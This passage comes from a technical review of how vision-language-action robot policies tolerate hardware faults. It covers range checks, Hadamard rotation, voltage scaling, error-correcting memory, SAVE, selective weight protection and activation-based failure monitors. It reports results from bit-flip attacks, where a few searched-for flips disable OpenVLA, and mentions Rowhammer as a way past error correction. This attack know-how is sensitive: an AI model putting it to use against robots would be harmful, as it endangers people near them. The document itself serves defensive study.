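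The result is relevant to VLA models because several of them use similar transformers, but there are good reasons why it may not carry over to robot control:

- The assumed hardware detects its own errors and discards the affected products, so a fault can only remove a contribution. On ordinary hardware, a fault can also add a very large wrong number.
- Normalization, the residual additions and the output layer all remain free of faults. In the earlier experiments, errors did some of their worst damage through normalization and the output layer.
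- Each sequence gets new faults, whereas a wrong weight in a robot's memory pushes the arm in a similar way at every step.
- The score is the average error in predicting text. A model can do well on average while making an occasional bad mistake, and one badly timed gripper command can end a robot's task.

In these experiments, training also has to include faults from the start, and it requires more data as the fault rate rises. A VLA developer usually starts with a backbone that someone else trained on fault-free hardware. Fine-tuning that backbone with faults on a few hundred demonstrations might add much less robustness.

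### Does joint training make a policy more sensitive?

The claim that training all the parts of an end-to-end policy together makes it more sensitive to internal faults remains a hypothesis. Testing it would require injecting the same fault into two policies with the same structure and task, one with its parts trained jointly and the other with its parts trained separately. The best-known comparisons of joint and separate training, by Levine and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, did not include fault injection. Jha and colleagues injected faults into modular driving systems, and Wan and colleagues into an end-to-end drone policy, but the two studies used different vehicles, networks and definitions of failure. Wan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that fault research on autonomous vehicles had concentrated on modular systems.

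Either a modular policy or a jointly trained network could plausibly be less sensitive to internal errors. A modular policy that passes only an object's three coordinates to its control layers blocks any error that leaves the coordinates unchanged. A jointly trained network with thousands of numbers at the same point lets many more errors through. But those numbers can hold the same information several times over, while a modular policy has no substitute for a wrong coordinate. Joint training also lets later layers learn to compensate for errors in earlier ones, if such errors occur during training.

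The drone results show how much that last condition matters. Both versions of the network have the same structure and turn images directly into action scores. At a bit error rate of 1%, the success rate fell by 55 percentage points for the version trained without errors and by 14 for the version trained with them. Two end-to-end policies can therefore differ greatly in sensitivity, whatever effect joint training has by itself.

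For a fair comparison, researchers could flip the same bits in the 2015 experiment's jointly trained policy and in the alternative with fixed vision layers and feature points. The task must be easy enough for both policies to succeed about equally often before the flips, because flips can't lower the success rate of a policy that always fails. Separate training may leave the weights at a different scale, so the same flip could cause a larger error in one policy than in the other. Another run should therefore match the errors by their size relative to the weights in each layer.

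## Detecting and containing internal errors at run time

Run-time protections catch or limit errors while the robot is working, without changing the trained policy. They use extra circuits, reliable memory, repeated calculations or a second program that monitors the network. They avoid the need to retrain the policy with injected errors, which is too expensive for most developers when the model has billions of weights. Checks that add little computation miss errors that look normal, and thorough checks can double or triple the computation.

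### Range checks

Very large wrong values do the most damage and are the easiest to recognize. In their 2021 study of learned navigation, Wan and colleagues recorded the smallest and largest weights in each layer after training and widened this range by 10%. If a weight falls outside the range during use, the program skips the operations that involve it, which has the same effect as setting it to zero. Most weights in these networks are close to zero, so zero is a reasonable guess at the lost value.

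With bit flips in the weights, this check roughly doubled the success rate on the grid task and increased the drone's flight distance by 39%. It added less than 3% to the running time and needed no extra stored bits.

The check works because the fixed-point formats in that study can hold numbers well outside the range of the real weights. Per-channel INT8, the format in the VLA bit-flip experiments, does not have this extra range. It stores the largest weight in each row as 127 or −127, so a 10% margin extends the limit to about 140, but a signed eight-bit integer can only hold values from −128 to 127. The same check would therefore never detect a bit flip in these weights.

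The results of matrix multiplications are easier to check for errors. In the processor that Xie and colleagues designed, each result has 24 bits, but the next step rounds it to eight, so any result larger than 127 times the rounding scale is outside the expected range. A row of comparators at the end of the multiplier array sets these results to zero. The comparators add 0.08% to the chip's area and 0.10% to its power.

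At a bit error rate of $10^{-5}$, this circuit raised the Minecraft planner's success rate from 0% to 85% at making a wooden pickaxe and from 0% to 83% at making a stone one. Even without the circuit, the controller tolerates more errors than the planner. At an error rate of $5 \times 10^{-3}$, the circuit raised the controller's success rate on the same tasks by up to 73 and 48 percentage points, respectively.

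An error within the normal range still passes. Suppose the rounding scale is 100, so that results between −12,700 and 12,700 count as normal, and the correct result is 3,000:

| Value of the flipped bit | Faulty result | Result after the check | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,194,304 | 4,197,304 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 16,384 | 19,384 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 8,192 | 11,192 | 11,192 | 8,192 |
| 4 | 3,004 | 3,004 | 4 |

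The check reduces an error of four million to 3,000, but it can't restore the correct result. It doesn't catch the flip that causes the largest remaining error, because 11,192 is a normal size for a result.

False zeros, which made up about half of the corrupted values in the gate-level simulations, also pass. A wrong weight will often pass too. For example, flipping the sign bit of a positive INT8 weight lowers it by 128 steps, so if its input is 40, a result of 3,000 falls to −2,120.

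A range check can also cause errors in a network that is working correctly. An unfamiliar scene may produce an unusually large but correct result. Ordinary rounding would cap that result at the top of the range, but this circuit replaces it with zero. The limits therefore have to come from data that covers the robot's normal work.

### Spreading out the large values

The normal range is especially wide in the planner, because its language model produces a few very large activations. Xie and colleagues narrow the range by rotating the activations with a Hadamard matrix. The smallest one is

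$$H_2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It turns the vector (12, 2) into $(14/\sqrt2,\ 10/\sqrt2)$, or about (9.9, 7.1). The largest value falls from 12 to 9.9, but the vector's length stays the same. Larger matrices with the same pattern can reduce the largest value much more. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, a single value of 640 becomes 4,096 values of 10 or −10.

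Like the rotation used for four-bit rounding, this one leaves the network's error-free output unchanged. Beforehand, engineers can multiply the matrix into the weights that produce the vector and its inverse into the weights that use the vector, so the rotation adds no calculation at run time. The RMSNorm in between doesn't interfere, because a rotation preserves the root mean square. LayerNorm would need an adjustment, because a rotation changes the mean.

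Xie and colleagues attribute the rotation's benefit mainly to normalization, since a single error should distort the statistics less when no activation is unusually large. But the narrower range of activations may matter more, because an error of a given size changes the root mean square by about the same amount, on average, before and after the rotation. If the normal range shrinks from ±640 to ±20, the range check can catch an error of 200 that it would otherwise have missed.

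In experiments, the two protections worked well together. On the stone pickaxe task, the planner with both protections succeeded in 90.5% of runs at a bit error rate of $10^{-3}$ and in 85.6% at $10^{-2}$, where about 21% of the 24-bit results contain at least one wrong bit. Without protection, the planner began to fail at a bit error rate 500,000 times lower than that.

This is surprisingly good for a model with no training on errors, since the ordinary language models McCourt and colleagues tested deteriorated quickly when random blocks of results became zero. The difference may be because McCourt's team scored every predicted word, whereas a Minecraft plan can succeed despite some badly chosen words.

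At 0.75 volts, the unprotected agent almost never succeeded. The range check alone restored the average success rate over eight tasks to 71% of its error-free level, and adding the rotation raised this to 97%.

### Matching the voltage to the moment

The controller has a further protection that decides when the processor can afford errors. It relies on the entropy of the controller's action choice,

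$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of action $i$. If four actions are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17. The voltage goes down when the entropy is high, as during the search for a tree, and up when it is low, as during chopping.

Xie and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict the entropy of the controller's output from the game image and the current subtask. Computing the entropy from the output itself would be too late, because the controller would already have run at some voltage, possibly with errors. The network has about 55,000 weights, learned from more than 250,000 frames, and always runs at the normal voltage. Its predictions account for 92% of the variation in the true entropy.

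The system adjusts the voltage every five steps. The success rate fell when it waited 10 or 20 steps, presumably because the agent could start a critical action while the voltage was still low. With the range check, the best settings lowered the effective voltage by 11.2% on one task and 13.2% on the other, compared with a constant voltage that achieved the same success rate.

Voltage control saves energy but doesn't make the agent more tolerant of errors. Of the 40.6% saving in computing energy across the eight tasks, the range check contributed 11.1 percentage points, the rotation 18.8 and the voltage control 10.7. Transferring voltage control to a robot arm may take some work, because a direct regression or flow-matching head doesn't produce action probabilities. An engineer would need another sign of a critical moment, such as the gripper's distance from the object.

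### Error correction, checksums and duplication

Xie and colleagues assume in their experiments that the weights in memory are correct. Several standard methods can help ensure this or detect errors in the arithmetic. The overheads below for error-correcting memory and triple computation come from *SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), and the overhead for double computation comes from Xie and colleagues.

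| Protection | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Repairs one wrong bit per word and detects two | Some cases of three or more wrong bits in a word, and all arithmetic errors | 10–20% more memory, 2–3% lower speed |
| Checksum over stored weights | Most changes since the last check | Changes that cancel, and arithmetic errors | Rereading the weights, plus a clean copy for repairs |
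| Checksum within a multiplication | Most wrong results of that multiplication | Errors that cancel, and errors in other operations | A little extra arithmetic, plus repeating faulty calculations |
| Computing twice | Results that differ | A wrong weight that both calculations use | At least twice the computation |
| Computing three times and voting | Outvotes one wrong result | A wrong weight that all three use | Three times the computation |

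Error-correcting memory is very effective when wrong bits are rare and scattered. A common design adds eight check bits to every 64-bit word, or about 0.9 gigabytes of extra memory for 7 billion INT8 weights. If errors are independent and the bit error rate is $10^{-7}$, a model of this size would have about a 2% chance of containing a word with two or more wrong bits. At $10^{-5}$ there would be about 220 such words, and at $10^{-4}$ about 22,000.

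Such memory would also correct the three selected bit flips that stopped OpenVLA, as long as they were in different memory words. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* assumes that the robot has no effective error correction. Zheng and colleagues write that many off-the-shelf GPUs lack error correction, and they also cite Rowhammer attacks designed to get past it.

The simplest checksum is a sum. If four weights are stored as the 8-bit integers 5, −3, 12 and 7, their sum is 21. Flipping the sign bit of the 5 turns it into −123. The sum becomes −107, so the next check detects the change. But if the sign bit of the −3 also flips, that weight becomes 125 and the sum is 21 again. More elaborate signatures make this kind of cancellation much less likely.

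A similar method can check a matrix multiplication as it runs. Suppose a layer's weight matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The engineer adds a third row with their sum, (4, 6). For the input (5, 1), the outputs are 7, 19 and 26, and the last must equal the sum of the other two. If an error changes 19 to 27, the sum no longer matches. The check also catches a wrong weight if the third row was computed before the weight was damaged and the input to that weight isn't zero.

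Xie and colleagues compared their protections with three alternatives at reduced voltage. Computing everything twice was reliable but used too much energy. Checksums became impractical below 0.85 volts because errors were so frequent that the processor kept repeating its work. The third alternative used a circuit to skip every result with a timing error, but it skipped so many that the agent performed badly. On the two pickaxe tasks, their design used 35.0% and 33.8% less energy than the best alternative.

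### Using a small amount of reliable memory

Zheng and colleagues' system, SAVE, combines several low-overhead checks in software. It relies on a small region of memory that is protected from bit flips on some chips. On NVIDIA's Orin, a common computer for robots and vehicles, this region holds 5 to 6 megabytes, or 0.009% of total memory. Running a network entirely inside it would take more than 1,000 times as long, because data would have to move in and out constantly.

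SAVE therefore analyses the network in advance and sorts the bits of each number into three groups:

- Robust bits barely change the result, for example because they represent less than 0.00001.
- Ranging bits have only one valid value given the possible range of the number, so a range check can catch a flip.
- Vulnerable bits could change the result without leaving the normal range.

To test the sorting, Zheng and colleagues flipped each of the 374 million weight bits in an image classifier, one at a time. SAVE labelled 76.5% of the bits robust, and flipping these never caused harm. Another 10.9% were also harmless to flip, but SAVE did not label them robust. Flipping the remaining 12.5% could cause harm.

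While the network runs, SAVE works as follows:

1. It gives priority in the reliable region to the activations with the most vulnerable bits, and leaves the weights and other activations in ordinary memory.
2. After each layer, it copies that layer's weights back to the CPU and compares them with the originals, while the GPU computes the next layer.
3. It checks the ranges of activations in ordinary memory. For vulnerable bits, it recomputes multiplications on the CPU with small integers, which takes far less time than floating-point arithmetic.
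4. If it finds an error, it restarts the calculation from the faulty layer.

SAVE added less than 9% to the running time in the main tests and 10% to 15% in a separate test with lower-precision numbers. It also used 20% more CPU capacity and kept a second copy of the weights in the CPU's memory. SAVE preserved an image classifier's accuracy through 4,096 simulated bit flips, whereas three consecutive flips reduced the unprotected classifier's accuracy to below 5%.

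The comparison with error-correcting memory is somewhat unfair. Zheng and colleagues count the error-corrected network as a complete failure once it has two flipped bits, but such memory can repair any number of flips if each is in a different word.

The evidence is also weaker for robots than for image classifiers. For the four decision and robot models, the researchers checked only whether the arm could physically reach the commanded position, not whether the robot completed a task. An action that sends the gripper to the wrong side of the table would pass this check.

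With a large VLA model, the robot might act on a damaged weight two or three times before a full check finishes. Copying OpenVLA's 15 gigabytes of weights over a 25-gigabyte-per-second link takes 0.6 seconds, while OpenVLA-OFT computes its actions in 225 milliseconds. SAVE also doesn't yet protect the stored keys and values of a language model, which $\pi_0$ reuses in every refinement step.

### Protecting only the most harmful weights

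The most harmful bits in OpenVLA are concentrated in an early language block, block 1, so protecting that block alone might be enough. To test this, the researchers behind *Bit-Flip Attacks* barred their search from the protected weights and let it choose new flips from the rest. These are the closed-loop success rates in 30 trials per condition, compared with 90% without flips:

| Protected weights | 3 selected flips | 10 selected flips | 100 selected flips |
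|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | not reported |
| Block 1 (3.1%) | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Random selection (3.0%) | 10% | not reported | not reported |

Guarding 3.1% of the weights kept the policy working at 100 flips, with a success rate of 60% (95% interval 41% to 77%), although it lost about a third of its successes. Guarding randomly selected weights hardly helped, so the choice of weights mattered.

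For OpenVLA-OFT, the researchers measured how many flips it took to move the action by more than 0.5 in open loop:

| Protected weights | Flips needed | Deviation with 3 flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.83 |
| Action head (2.3%) | 3 | 0.75 |
| Action head and block 1 (5.3%) | 100 | 0.14 |
| Blocks 0 to 5 (20.6%) | 100 | 0.12 |

The action head result shows why a defence needs testing against newly chosen errors. Many of the most harmful flips were in the action head, so replaying the original flips with the head protected would have cancelled those flips and made the defence look useful. A new search with the head protected found harmful flips in block 1 instead, where three were again enough. With block 1 protected in the original OpenVLA, the search found flips in blocks 9, 19 and 23, but these did much less harm.

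Even a new search can't prove that a defence is safe, because a better search might need fewer than 100 flips, just as one lowered the count for $\pi_0$.

Selective protection of 14% of the action expert's weights failed on $\pi_0$ because the search found enough harmful bits in the rest. This fits the earlier finding that the expert has several sensitive layers rather than one.

The researchers simulated the protection by excluding weights from the search, so they didn't measure the overhead of a real mechanism. Check bits for 3.1% of a 7-billion-weight model would take about 27 megabytes, compared with 0.9 gigabytes for the whole model. The larger saving may be in time, because a program could recheck block 1 about 32 times as often as the whole model. But if the robot's memory already has error correction, using it for every weight is simpler and also covers $\pi_0$. Random faults are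 another reason to protect every weight, since about 97% of them would fall outside the guarded block.

### Monitors that read activations

A monitor can estimate from the policy's activations whether the robot is about to fail. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested such a monitor on five LIBERO-Long tasks. They covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which lowered OpenVLA's successes from 57 to 17 out of 100 trials. At each step they recorded one vector of activations inside an MLP, and they trained a simple classifier to recognize the steps shortly before a failure.

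The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen step from the last 15 before a failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other step, so guessing gives 0.5. At layer 16, the classifier reached 0.972 in the failed trials. A monitor that used only how much the action varied when the image shifted slightly reached 0.496, so the activations contained information that the actions didn't.

The AUROC of 0.972 probably overstates how well the monitor would work on a robot. The training and test trials used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Many failures may also be timeouts, so the classifier could partly be detecting the end of a trial. When the researchers moved the camera image around instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

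The monitor also raised an average of 3.32 warnings per trial with undisturbed images. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed 43 of its 100 undisturbed trials in the main comparison, but a single failure hardly warrants three warnings.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, try to explain the failure as well as detect it. Their method, MIND, uses a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features and names those that reliably match a concept, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". It keeps only names that still fit in new trials. To test whether OpenVLA acts on the movement features, the researchers fixed them at a high value one at a time. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the robot then moved in the named way on at least 92% of steps, compared with at most 25% before.

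For each named feature, MIND tracks whether it is active now, how often it has been active over three time windows, and how often it switches on and off. The alarm score is a weighted sum of these numbers, and MIND triggers an alarm only after several consecutive high scores. Because the score is a sum, MIND can show which features raised it. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, MIND reports that the policy is about to close the gripper too early.

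On $\pi_{0.5}$, MIND reached an AUROC of 0.991 and raised half as many false alarms as a monitor that used the raw activations, which reached an AUROC of 0.988.

These scores don't show how well either monitor would detect a flipped bit. Mahato and Ren disturbed only the camera image, and Ahmed and colleagues designed MIND for unfamiliar conditions and small action errors that build up. The closest evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who compared SAVE with Dr.DNA, an earlier method that uses unusual activation distributions to detect and correct bit flips. Dr.DNA kept accuracy within about 1% of normal, which suggests that activation statistics can reveal internal faults. But that comparison again judged the robot models only by whether their actions were reachable.

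A monitor's position in the network also limits what it can detect. A fault in block 1 of OpenVLA changes the activations that the monitor at layer 16 reads. A fault in the action head, which comes after layer 16, changes nothing at that layer until the arm has moved and the camera has recorded the result. For nearly all the selected flips in the real-arm test of $\pi_{0.5}$, a monitor in the middle of the network could have detected the fault only after it affected the arm's movement.

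### After the alarm

MIND offers no way to recover from a failure, and the right response depends on the cause. Recomputing removes a brief arithmetic error but repeats the effect of a wrong weight. Reloading repairs a wrong weight but not a defective multiplier. Neither helps if the network is working correctly and the scene is simply unfamiliar. A robot could narrow down the cause in four steps:

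1. Run the network again on the same image, with the same starting noise if it has a flow-matching head. If the action changes by more than normal rounding differences, run it a third time and use the action that appears twice.
2. If the action stays the same, compare the weights with their checksums and reload any damaged part. At 3 gigabytes per second, one of OpenVLA's language blocks in INT8 takes less than a tenth of a second and the whole model more than two seconds. If the same error returns, the memory cell is probably defective or under attack, so the program should put those weights elsewhere.
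3. If the weights are intact, repeat the calculation on another processor. A different action suggests a permanent defect in one of them.
4. If everything agrees, treat the alarm as a problem with the scene or as a false alarm, and hand over to a person or a simpler controller.

Policies that output several actions at a time, such as $\pi_0$, allow some time for these checks, because the robot can continue with actions it has already computed. If the fault affected those actions, continuing makes things worse.

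An arm on a table can stop as a last resort, but a drone in the air or a car in traffic can't safely do the same. Even an arm needs a low-level controller that can hold its position without the network. In the trials where Mahato and Ren counted the warnings, the robot paused during each warning, for a total of 2.63% of the steps. Such short pauses may be acceptable, but calling a person three times per task would not be, so the robot would have to run the automatic checks first and call for help only when they find nothing it can repair.
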